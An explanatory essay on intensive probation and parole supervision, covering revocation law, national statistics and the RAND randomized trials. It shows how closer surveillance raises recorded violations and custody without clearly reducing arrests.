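# Intensive supervision experiments and whether more surveillance of offenders improves outcomes

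## Probation, parole and the rise of intensive supervision

Probation is a sentence served in the community under conditions set by a court. Parole (or supervised release) is conditional freedom for someone who has served part of a prison sentence. Intensive supervision is a stricter form of either. Its officers have smaller caseloads, see the people they supervise more often, test them for drugs more often and enforce the rules more tightly.

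American states adopted intensive supervision on a large scale in the 1980s, hoping to reduce crime and prison populations. RAND, a California research organization, evaluated it in randomized trials at 14 sites between 1986 and 1991. It mostly found that intensive supervision led to more recorded rule violations and more returns to custody, but not to fewer arrests for new crimes. How well those results reflect actual crime is still debatable. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they decide how much of a system's activity to inspect and how to interpret the small breaches they find.

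### One person's year under supervision

In an invented case, a Los Angeles County court convicts Ray, 29, of a drug felony in January 1988. The judge could send him to prison but puts him on probation instead. Ray agrees to conditions that require him to report to a probation officer, stay off drugs, take drug tests, hold a job, keep a curfew and pay a monthly fee.

A probationer who oversleeps and misses an appointment has committed a technical violation, a breach of a supervision condition that isn't charged as a new crime. It may well never reach his file. In *An Evaluation of Intensive Probation in California*, Petersilia and Turner (1991) reported that routine caseloads in Los Angeles and Contra Costa counties ran to 150 or 200 people per officer, and that the Los Angeles standard for routine cases was one contact a month, with no type specified. Some places in the state had 400 people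 per officer. Over the previous decade, the number of Californians on probation had grown by half while the number of officers had shrunk by a fifth, nearly doubling the number of people per officer.

In July Ray tests positive for cocaine. His officer can warn him, tighten his conditions, or ask the court for revocation, which would end his conditional freedom and send him to jail or prison. She warns him. In October he fails another test, and she asks for revocation. If the judge agrees, Ray will finish the year in a cell, although no prosecutor has charged him with anything since January.

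Ray's brother, who left prison on parole that same winter, lives under much the same rules and can go back to prison for the same lapses, though a parole board will usually make that decision.

Ray's failed tests show that the word "technical" is imprecise, because possessing cocaine is a crime. Petersilia and Turner define a violation as technical if it is not a crime or if nobody prosecutes it as one. A drug case or a petty theft therefore becomes a technical violation when the prosecutor leaves it to the probation department. As a result, counts of technical violations include some real offences along with missed appointments, in proportions that depend on local practice.

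### How a revocation hearing differs from a trial

Until the 1970s, Ray might not have had a hearing. In the leading case, *Gagnon v. Scarpelli* (1973), police had arrested Scarpelli, who was on probation for a felony, after a burglary. He admitted his part in it but later claimed that the admission was false and made under duress. The authorities revoked his probation without a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that due process entitles probationers to a preliminary and a final hearing, as it had held for parolees a year earlier in *Morrissey v. Brewer*.

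A revocation hearing offers much weaker protections than a trial. Revocation is "not a stage of a criminal prosecution", according to the opinion on FindLaw, although it deprives a person of his liberty. Ray gets written notice of the alleged violations in advance, and he can present evidence and challenge witnesses. Whether he has a right to a lawyer depends on the case. A law review article of the time, *The Right to Counsel and Due Process in Probation Revocation Proceedings*, argued that this left the meaning of due process in grave doubt. *Violations of Probation Release Conditions and Criminal Recidivism* (Souryal, 1996) explains that the sentencing judge makes the decision and that the standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. So a judge who thinks it 60% likely that Ray used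 cocaine would have to acquit him at a trial, but could send him to prison at a revocation hearing.

Once an officer detects a violation of probation or parole, sending the offender to prison takes few steps and costs the state much less than a prosecution.

### How many people this affects today

About 3,681,900 American adults, or one in 73, were on probation or parole at the end of 2024, according to the latest official count in *Probation and Parole in the United States, 2024* (Kaeble, 2026), a bulletin of the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics. Of these, 3,030,500 were on probation and 663,800 on parole, including a few on both. Among agencies with comparable data, the total had fallen by 24% in ten years. Where agencies reported how supervision ended, 58% of people leaving probation had completed it and 18% had gone to jail or prison. Of those leaving parole, 62% had completed it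 and 29% had gone to jail or prison.

It is harder to determine how many of them went to prison for technical violations. The most useful national figure comes from the CSG Justice Center, the nonprofit research arm of the Council of State Governments, which collects data from all 50 state corrections departments. Its *Supervision Violations and Their Impact on Incarceration* reports about 497,000 admissions to state prisons in 2023. Nearly 200,000 were for violations of probation or parole. Technical violations accounted for over 110,000 of these, or more than a fifth of all admissions. On any given day, one in five state prisoners was there for a supervision violation of some kind, according to another of the center's pages, *Supervision Violations Impact on Incarceration*.

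*Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025) gives a very similar number in the federal prison statistics, 111,385 admissions for "conditional supervision violations". The similarity is a coincidence, because the two figures count different groups. The federal figure includes people who returned for new crimes, and it leaves out most people who failed on probation because the Bureau counts them as new court commitments.

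None of these counts is very reliable. The CSG Justice Center warned in an earlier report, *Confined and Costly*, that it is often hard to tell whether an imprisonment followed a new offence or a technical violation, even in states that keep data. Florida reports no technical admissions to the Bureau. Kaeble's tables list 77,970 people who left probation for incarceration under their existing sentence and 50,500 who left with a new one, which would suggest that revocation without a new conviction is more common. But the type of exit is missing for almost two in five reported exits.

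One popular claim from the CSG report, that supervision violations for new criminal activity make up less than 2% of all arrests, deserves more suspicion than the rest. The analysts calculated this figure by dividing *prison admissions* for new crimes by the country's total arrests. Most arrests never lead to prison, so the real share of arrests that involve people on supervision is almost certainly much higher.

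Revocations of probation and parole rose from 17% of state prison admissions in 1980 to 30% in 1992, according to figures Souryal cites. CSG puts the share at 40% for 2023, though its figure comes from a different data collection.

### Smaller caseloads before 1980

Probation began as charity. In 1841 John Augustus, a Boston shoemaker, started posting bail for defendants he thought he could reform, and those who did well under his supervision avoided the House of Correction. Massachusetts passed the first probation statute in 1878. The official purpose of probation remained treatment well into the 1960s, so large caseloads were seen as a problem because they left officers too little time to help the people they supervised.

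Several agencies tested the idea. California set up special parole units with small caseloads in the 1950s. In the 1960s, the San Francisco Project assigned people on federal supervision to caseloads of different sizes. In the 1970s, England's Home Office ran a study called IMPACT, in which probation officers with lighter caseloads gave extra attention to people with longer records or more personal problems. Some groups showed scattered gains, but none of these efforts reliably reduced new offences, and in San Francisco the closely supervised group had more technical violations. Souryal, drawing on the criminologists Todd Clear and Patricia Hardyman, remarks that the disappointing results of the early 1960s should have made the planners of the 1980s hesitate.

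In 1974 Robert Martinson and his colleagues published a review of correctional treatment that became famous for the phrase "nothing works". Faith in rehabilitation collapsed, and probation departments began to describe their job as control. When small caseloads came back, the new reason for them was that an officer with 30 people could watch them.

### Three kinds of program and why every state wanted one

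Intensive supervision never had a standard form. Petersilia (1993), in *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole*, a summary that she wrote with Turner for the National Institute of Justice, sorts the programs by what they replace:

- **Prison diversion** takes people who are on their way to prison, generally the lower-risk ones, and supervises them in the community instead.
- **Enhanced probation** takes people already on probation whose offences or conduct make routine supervision look too weak, and watches them more closely.
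- **Enhanced parole** does the same with people who have come out of prison.

The distinction affects costs. A diversion program saves a prison bed for every participant who would otherwise have gone to prison. An enhancement program immediately costs more than the routine supervision it replaces, and can pay for itself later only if closer supervision prevents enough crime to keep people out of prison.

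On paper, the California counties' programs were much more intensive than routine supervision. Contra Costa planned for 40 people per officer, Los Angeles for 33 and Ventura for 19. The Los Angeles program called for three to five face-to-face meetings a week and two phone calls at the start. Contra Costa, which took only people with drug-related convictions, began with a weekly drug test. Participants who behaved moved through lighter phases and eventually back to routine probation.

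Every state adopted some form of intensive supervision between 1980 and 1990. The immediate pressure was prison crowding. The number of prisoners tripled between 1975 and the early 1990s, by which time 36 states were running all or part of their prison systems under court orders or consent decrees to reduce crowding. Judges were also putting more serious offenders on probation. In California, 40% of the adults who started probation in 1988 had felony convictions from the superior courts, and several of the state's probation departments could actively supervise fewer than a third of the people assigned to them. Nationally, police rearrested 43% of felons on state probation for another felony within three years. Intensive supervision appealed to legislators who couldn't afford more prisons and didn't trust ordinary probation, because it offered a sanction between the two.

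In theory, close supervision would deter people from offending and give them fewer chances to do so. Supporters also made a fairness argument that didn't depend on reducing crime. They said some offences deserve more than probation but less than prison, and courts should have a penalty in between. Michael Tonry, a sentencing scholar whom Souryal quotes, argued that intensive supervision appealed to probation administrators because it let them be "tough on crime", which won their departments credibility.

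### What Georgia and New Jersey claimed

The early results looked excellent. Georgia's program became the model for the rest of the country, and its participants had low recidivism, kept their jobs, and paid restitution to victims and a monthly fee towards their own supervision. Billie Erwin evaluated it in 1987, and Frank Pearson and Alice Harper published an evaluation of New Jersey's program in 1990. Fewer than 5% of participants in these two states were convicted of new offences. Across published evaluations generally, fewer than 10% of participants were rearrested while in a program, nearly all of them for technical violations. Many programs claimed to save at least $10,000 a year for each person who would otherwise have gone to prison.

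Petersilia and Turner did not believe these numbers showed what the programs had achieved. Their main objection was to how participants were selected. Judges were cautious with an untried sentence, and most programs accepted only property offenders with minor criminal records. These offenders reoffend less than others under any kind of supervision.

Comparing conviction rates between programs can be badly misleading when judges send lower-risk people to intensive supervision. Suppose that 4 in 100 low-risk people and 20 in 100 high-risk people are convicted of a new crime within a year, however they are supervised. If judges send only low-risk people to the intensive program, its conviction rate will be 4%. If routine probation has an even mix of the two groups, its rate will be 12%. The intensive program's rate is a third of routine probation's, even though the program had no effect on anyone's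 chance of conviction.

The claimed savings were similarly weak because they assumed that participants would otherwise have gone to prison, and the evidence for that was often a judge's certificate. A judge can sign one for someone who would really have got ordinary probation. If that is true of 50 out of 100 participants, the claimed saving of $1 million a year falls to $500,000, and the state must still pay for those 50 people's extra supervision.

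Results from other states were mixed. Illinois reported savings, as New Jersey had, but Massachusetts and Wisconsin did not. Iowa reported less recidivism, while Ohio and Wisconsin reported no reduction. The earlier evaluations had no matched comparison groups, so they could not show whether Iowa had run a better program than Ohio or had picked people who were less likely to reoffend.

The remedy was to assign offenders to intensive supervision at random. According to Petersilia and Turner, as of 1986 nobody had completed a random-assignment evaluation of intensive supervision for adults; the San Francisco Project belonged to the older casework tradition. By then states were already copying Georgia's program. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the federal Justice Department, offered to fund local programs on the Georgia model if the agencies running them gave up control over which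 eligible people would enter. It hired RAND to make the assignments.

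## How closer watching changes both behaviour and the record

RAND's trials tested whether watching offenders more closely reduces crime. Closer watching can also push offenders towards crime, and it changes how much of their conduct officers and police discover. Arrest counts reflect all of these effects combined.

### How watching could reduce crime

Deterrence depends on people expecting to be punished. Ray, the invented Los Angeles probationer, may leave a parked car alone if he thinks the police will connect him with the theft. Criminologists divide the threat of punishment into certainty, speed and severity, which matter in that order in the research that Tyler (2024) summarizes. Deterrence often reduces crime, but usually not by much. Tyler cites the criminologist Raymond Paternoster, who called the link between perceived risk and offending modest to negligible. He also cites a 1993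 study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variance.

Researchers disagree about whether intensive supervision changes the certainty or the severity of the threatened punishment. Petersilia treats it mainly as a change in certainty, since an officer who watches more closely should catch more. Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues (2010), in *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders*, treat the number of office visits as a matter of severity, because each visit takes time and trouble. They ran a trial of reduced supervision in Philadelphia, and they call the theoretical case for expecting more crime from less supervision "manifestly weak" because cutting visits doesn't change the number of police, the risk of arrest or the usual sentences.

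The effect of closer supervision depends largely on what an officer can detect. A drug test makes drug use more likely to be discovered, but it doesn't detect burglary. Participants in Contra Costa County's intensive program told RAND's researchers they thought their officers were more likely to catch them than routine probation officers would be, but they were talking about probation violations, especially drug violations. If this belief deterred participants, their positive drug tests should have fallen before their burglaries did.

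Petersilia and Turner doubted even that, because people with addictions seldom weigh risks. *Community Supervision & Public Safety*, a review of causal studies by Doleac and LaForest (2022), describes a trial in which Rudy Haapanen and Lee Britton randomly assigned high-risk young parolees in California to different frequencies of drug testing. More frequent testing made no significant difference to rearrests overall, and the people who took more tests had higher rates of arrest for violence.

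Supervision can also reduce crime by limiting opportunity. Someone who obeys a curfew can't rob anyone on the street at midnight, whether or not he fears arrest, and someone who obeys a ban on alcohol won't get into a drunken fight. But these conditions work only if people obey them. Petersilia estimates that contacts of all types in the RAND programs averaged less than two hours a month per person, which left 700-odd hours when people had to obey the conditions unwatched.

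The third route is incapacitation, which means preventing crime by locking people up. If Ray would commit four crimes in a year of freedom, three months in jail for failed drug tests prevents about one of them. This works even if Ray's attitude doesn't change, but the jail must have room for him. Most local jails did not have room for all the drug users that close testing found, according to *Probation in the U.S.* (1997). Petersilia adds that when technical violators crowd the prisons, other prisoners get out early. If Ray takes the place of someone who offends as often as he does, jailing him does not reduce crime overall.

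### How it could increase crime

Doleac and LaForest note that people may have to take time off work to meet their supervision officers. The Philadelphia probation department that Barnes and colleagues studied supervised over 40,000 people at a time and expected them all to report to one central office. They queued outside in all weathers, passed through a metal detector and could then wait hours for a brief meeting. Someone could lose their job just by following the rules, and would then have less reason to avoid further trouble.

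RAND's figures give this account little support. During the one-year follow-up, 56% of people under intensive supervision had some paid work, compared with 43% of those under routine supervision. Many of the programs pushed participants to find jobs, which may have outweighed the hours lost to appointments. The figures also count anyone who held a job at any point in the year, so a person who had work in January and lost it in March would still be included.

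Supervision may also provoke people. Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, argued that a sanction can reduce later crime, increase it or have no effect, depending on the offender, the offence and the social setting. He expected an increase, which he called defiance, when people see the sanction as illegitimate, have weak bonds to the community and to whoever imposes the sanction, and take pride in their isolation instead of feeling ashamed.

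Barnes and colleagues explain how routine office visits could meet these conditions. A day spent queueing to see an official can feel humiliating. Many people in the queue have no job or secure home, and so little to lose. In some neighbourhoods, a young man gains respect by standing up to a probation officer. This is all plausible, but their trial did not measure any of it. Braithwaite (2018) makes a much bolder claim, that defiance outweighs deterrence under most conditions.

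Frequent reporting also brings offenders together in waiting rooms, which may affect their behaviour. Psychologists who study delinquent teenagers describe "deviancy training", in which one teenager boasts about something he did, the others laugh or nod, and the group drifts towards doing more of it. Teenagers with only modest records seem most susceptible. If adults behave similarly, frequent reporting could do the most harm to low-risk people, by making them spend hours with people who offend more than they do. But the participants in Philadelphia were 40 years old on average, and Barnes and colleagues were unsure that the theory applied to them.

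Some indirect evidence suggests that low-risk people do badly in intensive programs. *A Quasi-Experimental Evaluation of an Intensive Rehabilitation Supervision Program* cites a 1990 review by Andrews, Bonta and Hoge, who found studies in which intensive services had no effect on low-risk offenders or increased their recidivism. Higher-risk offenders reoffended less when they received intensive services. The review concerned services such as treatment, though, and surveillance may have different effects.

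### Arrests count crime and detection together

None of the RAND sites could observe crime directly. They had official records, and the number of arrests in those records is a product of two things:

**recorded arrests = crimes committed × probability of arrest per crime**

Petersilia and Turner cite estimates that put the probability below 0.1 overall, with a range from 0.01 for drug dealing to 0.7 for murder.

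Suppose Ray commits 4 crimes a year on routine probation, each with a 0.08 chance of arrest. He can expect 4 × 0.08 = 0.32 arrests a year. Now suppose intensive supervision deters him from a fifth of his crimes, leaving 3.2 a year, but the local police have also got to know him, and his chance of arrest for each crime rises to 0.11. His expected arrests are now 3.2 × 0.11 = 0.35 a year. That is a 10% rise even though he commits 20% fewer crimes, so an evaluator with only arrest records would conclude that the program had made him worse.

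A detection effect is a rise in recorded misconduct caused by closer watching, without any rise in misconduct itself. In Ray's case, it outweighs a real improvement. Even a small increase in the chance of arrest can do this. With crime down 20%, arrests rise if that chance goes above 0.10.

The police involvement in this example is realistic, since police at some RAND sites knew who was in the intensive program and joined supervising officers on unannounced home visits. Petersilia and Turner accepted that this might have made it easier to connect participants with crimes, so crime might have fallen even though arrests did not. RAND checked for detection bias in California and found no sign of it, but the check relied on the same official records. Police in Redmond, Washington, went further in 1992, when they began an experiment in frequently stopping people on probation and parole. They believed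 it had reduced crime, but nobody had formally evaluated it by 1997.

Barry Nidorf, then the chief probation officer of Los Angeles County, thought that evaluators were reading the arrest figures backwards. He told Petersilia and Turner that the police treat an arrest as a success, so a program meant to protect the public could do the same when it quickly identifies and removes people who are committing crimes. He had a point, but his standard is too easy to meet, because a rise in arrests counts as catching people and a fall counts as deterring them. Evaluators would need an estimate of crime itself to show that a program had failed.

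Research on policing has the same problem. Vollaard and Hamed (2012), in *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All*, compared police records with a national victim survey for 21 areas of England and Wales between 2001 and 2008. The survey asks people what happened to them, so its count of crimes doesn't depend on what the police record. The two sources gave similar estimates of the effect of extra police on property crime, but different estimates for violent crime. Vollaard and Hamed concluded that more police reduce crime and also increase the share of it that gets into police statistics, which can badly bias studies based on those statistics.

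Victim surveys can't help with a probation trial, because victims rarely know which program the offender was in. But Anker, Doleac and Landersø separated deterrence from detection for individual offenders in a Danish study, *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*. In 2005 Denmark widened its DNA database from suspects in a few very serious crimes to almost anyone charged with the equivalent of an American felony. The share of charged people whose DNA was added rose from 4% in May to almost 40% in October. The study compared people charged before and after the change. Registration reduced recorded recidivism in the first year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%.

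Anker and colleagues separated deterrence from better detection by using the time that laboratories need to process DNA. A crime-scene sample takes about four weeks, so a charge that police file within days of the offence can't have come from a database match. If people registered in the DNA database face fewer of these fast charges, they must be committing fewer crimes. Slower charges reflect both deterrence and better detection. By comparing the two kinds of charge, the researchers estimated that registration led police to identify the offender 3 to 4 percentage points more often. Each 1% increase in the probability of detection reduced crime by about 2.7% over three years.

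Economists call this ratio an elasticity. Recorded arrests fall if crime drops by more than 1% for each 1% rise in detection, and rise if it drops by less. At the Danish ratio, a 10% increase in the chance of arrest would cut crime by about 23% and arrests by about 15%. In Ray's example, the chance of arrest rose by more than a third and crime fell by only a fifth, so his arrests increased.

The Danish result is hard to reconcile with Braithwaite's view that defiance usually outweighs deterrence, but the result may not apply to probation. Someone in a DNA database gives one sample and then hears nothing unless he commits a crime. He has no appointments to miss, and registered offenders in Denmark were more likely to find work or enrol in education. People under intensive supervision must meet requirements every week, and much of what the supervision detects is not crime in the ordinary sense.

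### Why more tests and more rules produce more violations

The agency decides how closely to check for technical violations. In Contra Costa, people on routine probation took an average of 0.2 drug tests a month, and people in the intensive program took 1.7. Over a year of freedom, that is 2.4 tests on routine probation and 20.4 in the intensive program.

Someone who uses drugs often enough to fail a test on 20% of days has a 0.8 chance of passing any one test. If the tests are independent, his chance of failing at least one of *n* tests is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Over a year, that is 41% with the 2.4 tests of routine probation and 99% with the 20.4 tests of the intensive program. The intensive program is therefore much more likely to record him as a violator, even though his drug use is the same.

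Testing this often can hide even a large improvement in behaviour. If he halves his drug use, so that he would fail a test on 10% of days, he still has an 88% chance of failing at least once under intensive testing. He would have to get below 3% of days for the intensive program to be no more likely to catch him than routine probation was before he cut back.

Real tests aren't fully independent. Traces of some drugs stay in the body for days, so two tests in the same week tend to agree, and a person jailed in April takes no more tests on the street that year. These effects lower the 99% somewhat but don't remove the gap. Petersilia thought frequent drug testing alone was virtually certain to produce many technical violations.

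Extra conditions have a similar effect, because each one is another rule that a probationer can break. If a probationer has four conditions, each with an independent 10% chance that his officer records a breach during the year, he has a 34% chance of at least one recorded breach. With eight such conditions, the chance is 57%. If closer checking also doubles the chance of a recorded breach to 20% for each condition, the chance of at least one rises to 83%. Intensive programs usually added conditions and checked them more closely, and their extra meetings gave probationers more appointments to miss.

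Whether an offender returns to custody then depends on how the officer and the judge respond. In a stricter program, Ray's officer would have requested revocation after his first failed test in July instead of giving him a warning, and Ray could have gone to jail three months earlier for the same conduct.

### What each account predicts

Jail also distorts arrest counts, because someone in a cell can't commit crimes outside. Petersilia and Turner therefore measured street time, the days in the follow-up period that a person spent outside custody. They divided each person's arrests by their street days and multiplied by 365 to get a yearly rate, so a man with one arrest in six months of freedom has a rate of two a year. This removes the effect of incapacitation from the comparison, leaving any changes in offending and detection.

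The table shows what should happen under intensive supervision if only one of these accounts is true.

| Account | Arrests | Technical violations | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fall | Fall | Falls |
| Fewer opportunities | Fall | Rise if people break the new conditions | Depends on the response to breaches |
| Incapacitation | Fall over the calendar year; no change per year of street time | No change, but more of them lead to revocation | Rises |
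| Lost jobs, defiance or worse company | Rise | Rise | Rises |
| Detection effect | Rise if police watch too; otherwise no change | Rise | Rises |

Technical violations and custody reveal little about which explanation is right, because both would rise under several very different explanations. Arrests per year of time out of custody are more informative. A clear fall would be good evidence that people were committing fewer crimes, because better detection would raise the figure. A rise could mean either more crime or better detection.

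RAND found roughly no change in arrests, which is the hardest result to interpret. The simplest explanation is that intensive supervision uncovered more broken rules but did not change crime. But a modest fall in crime could also have left arrests unchanged if the police had become slightly better at catching people in the program. A deterrent effect as strong as the Danish one is much less likely, because any increase in the chance of arrest should then have reduced arrests.

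## The RAND experiments in 14 jurisdictions

RAND's finding that arrests hardly changed is an average over 14 very different programs. Only eight compared intensive supervision with routine supervision. At four others, the control group was already under close supervision, and at the last two the experiment broke down. The results from individual sites are therefore more useful than the averages. At most sites, closer supervision led to more recorded violations and no fewer arrests, but in Ventura County, California, far fewer people in the stricter program were arrested again.

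### Who took part and who assigned them

Each site received $100,000 to $150,000 in federal money for a program lasting 18 to 24 months. About 2,000 adults in nine states took part. Most were men in their late twenties or early thirties with long criminal records. Agencies could choose whom to target, however, and 86% of participants in Dallas had already been to prison, compared with 5% in Contra Costa County.

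According to Petersilia, the rules excluded anyone whose current conviction was for a violent crime. The California counties did not follow this rule strictly. Petersilia and Turner list violent convictions for 28% of participants in Ventura, 15% in Los Angeles and 8% in Contra Costa. Ventura and Los Angeles had let officers nominate people because their current offence was especially serious.

Each agency screened its own caseload and sent RAND the names of eligible people. RAND's staff matched each name to the next place on a random list they had drawn up in advance. In the three California counties, judges insisted on intensive supervision for fewer than ten people, and RAND dropped those cases from the analysis.

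Probation officers often resist random assignment because they think they know what each client needs. Petersilia and Turner (1990), in *Intensive Supervision for High-Risk Probationers*, report that the California officers cooperated. Nearly all the participants had failed on probation before, and the officers admitted they didn't know what would work better. In Los Angeles, nobody could screen all 60,000 adults on probation, so RAND relied on officers to refer suitable people. The comparison between the two groups was still fair, but the participants may not have been typical of the county's high-risk probationers.

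### Where the figures came from

RAND had too little money to collect the data itself, so local staff filled in three forms for each person, one on their background, one six months into the follow-up year and one at its end. They also kept a calendar of the days each person spent in custody. College students did the work in Los Angeles, and a former probation officer did it in Ventura. In Contra Costa, an office secretary did it at first, and a former probation officer took over later. When RAND's researchers recoded small samples, they mostly got the same answers.

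A more serious problem is that the coders worked mainly from the notes in each probation officer's file. An officer supervising 40 people has more time to write notes, and is more likely to hear about an arrest, than one supervising 200. If some arrests in the control group never reached the file, the figures make intensive supervision look worse than it was. This bias would add to the effect of any difference in what the police noticed.

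The follow-up year began on the day of assignment. Most of the Californians still had a month or two of a jail sentence to serve, so they were free for less than a year even if they broke no rules. One year is also rather short, because earlier research found that recidivism keeps rising for about two years.

### How much supervision people received

People in the intensive programs met their officers 5.8 times a month on average, compared with 1.6 times under routine supervision. They took 1.4 drug tests a month, compared with 0.2. (Petersilia's text gives "just over two" tests a month, but her table has the lower figure.) At all eight sites with a routine control group, the intensive group had significantly more meetings and more tests.

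The programs still held fewer meetings than planned. Los Angeles planned 10.5 a month over the year and managed about four. The Texas parole programs required six meetings and four phone calls a month, according to CrimeSolutions' *Texas Intensive Supervision Parole Houston and Dallas*, a page on the Justice Department's site for rating programs. Houston held 4.0 meetings a month and Dallas 3.3.

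Staff in California told RAND they had promised high numbers to win local support, without any evidence that those numbers were right. As the programs went on, the violations officers found also left them less time for supervision, because the resulting paperwork and court hearings had to come before routine meetings.

### Results at each site

Each pair of figures in the table gives the intensive group first and the control group second. The last three columns give the percentage of people with each outcome during the year. Bold marks statistically significant differences, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

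| Site | Meetings a month | Drug tests a month | Arrested (%) | Technical violation (%) | Returned to prison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contra Costa | 2.7 / 0.5 | 1.7 / 0.2 | 29 / 27 | **64 / 41** | 2 / 4 |
| Los Angeles | 4.1 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 32 / 30 | 61 / 57 | 26 / 22 |
| Seattle | 3.4 / 0.8 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 46 / 36 | **73 / 48** | 6 / 5 |
| Santa Fe | 10.6 / 2.8 | 2.9 / 1.1 | 48 / 28 | 69 / 62 | 14 / 17 |
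| Des Moines | 5.8 / 3.8 | 2.8 / 1.0 | 24 / 29 | 59 / 55 | 39 / 23 |
| Winchester | 8.1 / 1.9 | 1.5 / 0.4 | 25 / 12 | **64 / 36** | 14 / 8 |
| Dallas | 3.3 / 1.5 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 39 / 30 | 20 / 13 | 28 / 17 |
| Houston | 4.0 / 1.9 | 0.7 / 0.0 | 44 / 40 | **81 / 33** | **35 / 20** |
| Ventura | 7.4 / 3.0 | 2.7 / 1.3 | **32 / 53** | 70 / 73 | 23 / 28 |
| Atlanta | 12.5 / 14.9 | 4.8 / 4.9 | 12 / 4 | 65 / 46 | 23 / 4 |
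| Macon | 16.1 / 17.7 | 5.8 / 3.7 | 42 / 38 | 100 / 96 | 8 / 21 |
| Waycross | 22.8 / 22.4 | 14.2 / 1.6 | 12 / 15 | 38 / 31 | 4 / 0 |
| Marion County | 12.2 / n.a. | 2.2 / n.a. | 33 / 50 | 92 / 58 | 50 / 25 |
| Milwaukee | 8.8 / n.a. | 0.7 / n.a. | **58 / 3** | **92 / 17** | **35 / 3** |
| Published average | 5.8 / 1.6 | 1.4 / 0.2 | 37 / 33 | 65 / 38 | 24 / 15 |

The intensive group had more technical violations at 13 of the 14 sites and more arrests at 10. Petersilia writes that arrests were higher at 11 sites and that none of the differences were significant, but her table shows a significant difference for Milwaukee. The longer account of the trials, *Intensive Probation and Parole* (1996), which RAND reprinted from a journal, adds that the new arrests were no less serious. Conviction rates for those arrests did not differ between the groups.

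Whether a violation led to prison depended heavily on local practice. In Contra Costa, 64% of the intensive group had a technical violation and 2% returned to prison. In Des Moines, 59% had a violation and 39% returned. Some of those returns followed new crimes, but arrests were slightly less common in Des Moines than in Contra Costa, so new crimes can't explain the gap.

### Why the averages mislead

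People usually quote the RAND results as arrest rates of 37% under intensive supervision and 33% for controls, and technical violation rates of 65% and 38%. These comparisons are uneven because the intensive supervision figures cover all 14 programs, while the control figures cover only the eight sites where the control group was on routine supervision. Milwaukee's 58% arrest rate therefore raises the intensive supervision average, but its 3% control rate is left out of the control average.

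A fairer comparison uses the same eight sites for both groups. The simple averages across these sites are 36% under intensive supervision against 29% for controls for arrests, 61% against 43% for violations, and about 21% against 15% for returns to prison. These averages are rough because Petersilia's tables don't list group sizes, so small and large sites count equally. The conclusion is similar, but the gap in violations shrinks from 27 points to 18 and the gap in arrests grows from 4 points to 7.

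Seven of the eight sites had more arrests in the intensive group. If intensive supervision made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence that recorded arrests rose and no evidence that they fell. All eight sites had more violations in the intensive group, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

### Houston and Contra Costa

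Houston shows most clearly how intensive supervision can fill prisons. Its program took parolees who were already likely to go back to prison. Over the year, 81% of the intensive group had a technical violation, compared with 33% of the controls. Arrest rates were similar. The program sent 21% of its participants back to prison for technical violations, while routine parole sent back 4%. By the end of the year about 30% of the intensive group and 18% of the controls were in prison. (The higher figures in the table appear to include people who returned to prison and got out again.)

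Better detection explains only part of the intensive group's higher rate of return to prison in Houston. About one in eight controls with a violation went back to prison for it. If the same share of violators in the intensive group had gone back, about 10% of that group would have returned, six points above the controls. In fact, 21% did. The other 11 points came from a tougher response to violators, or from each violator having broken more rules. An agency could therefore watch people as closely as Houston did and still send far fewer of them to prison.

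People in the Contra Costa program had to phone a recorded message six days a week and listen for their number. Anyone whose number came up had to take a drug test by the end of the next day. The intensive group had more violations than the controls, and had them sooner. A quarter of the intensive group went to jail for a violation, compared with 11% of the controls, but hardly anyone in either group went to prison.

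Contra Costa's two groups also differed by chance. Officials rated 54% of the intensive group as having a high need for drug treatment, but only 28% of the controls. Heavier drug use may therefore explain some of the intensive group's extra violations. Petersilia and Turner played this down because, within the county, a high need for treatment did not predict recidivism. But with only 85 people in each group, they could easily have missed such a link.

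The Los Angeles results do not fit the detection account well. People in the intensive program had almost seven times as many meetings as the controls, but 61% of them had a violation on file, compared with 57% of the controls. One possible reason for the small difference is that the county tested for drugs only about once every two months, even in its intensive program. Another is that the controls' violation rate was already high, which left less room for an increase.

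Los Angeles also ran a second intensive program with electronic ankle monitors. Because of delays with the equipment contract, only 44% of the people assigned to the program ever wore one. Even so, 35% of that group went to jail for technical violations, compared with 16% in the program without monitors. Meetings and arrests were about the same in both programs.

### Ventura is the main exception

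In Ventura, 32% of the intensive group had a new arrest, compared with 53% of the controls. A gap of that size would arise by chance at a single site about six times in 1,000. The probability of it arising by chance in at least one of the 14 sites is still only about 8%.

Ventura's control group was in an older program called the Community Resource Management Team, in which each officer supervised 50 people, rather than on routine probation. They met their officers three times a month, slightly more often than people in Contra Costa's *intensive* program did. So the Ventura experiment compared very close supervision with fairly close supervision, and its result can't show how either would compare with supervision by an officer who has 200 people.

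Ventura's officers worked closely with the police, and the intensive group had 13 law-enforcement checks a month compared with one for the controls. Such close monitoring makes crimes easier to detect, so the fall in arrests suggests a real fall in crime. Extra time in jail doesn't explain the fall, because fewer people in the intensive group than in the control group went to jail or prison for technical violations. The two groups were about equally likely to have jobs and to attend counselling, so the main difference between them was surveillance.

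Frequent drug testing may also explain why Ventura's two groups had similar violation rates, 70% and 73%. The controls already took about 16 tests over a year of freedom, enough to catch almost anyone who used drugs regularly, so doubling the number could add few new violators.

### Arrests per year of freedom

The evidence from Ventura weakens when Petersilia and Turner adjust for street time. These are the averages of the individual yearly arrest rates in each group:

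| County | Intensive | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Contra Costa | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Ventura | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Los Angeles | 1.3 (1.4 with electronic monitoring) | 0.8 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Petersilia and Turner considered this the most important finding of the California study.

The adjustment is less reliable than it looks because a few people who are quickly arrested and jailed can dominate the result. Suppose police arrest Ray after 30 days of freedom and he spends the rest of the year in jail. His rate is 1 ÷ 30 × 365, or about 12 arrests a year. If the nine other people in his group have no arrests, the group's average is 1.2 arrests a year, even though police made only one arrest.

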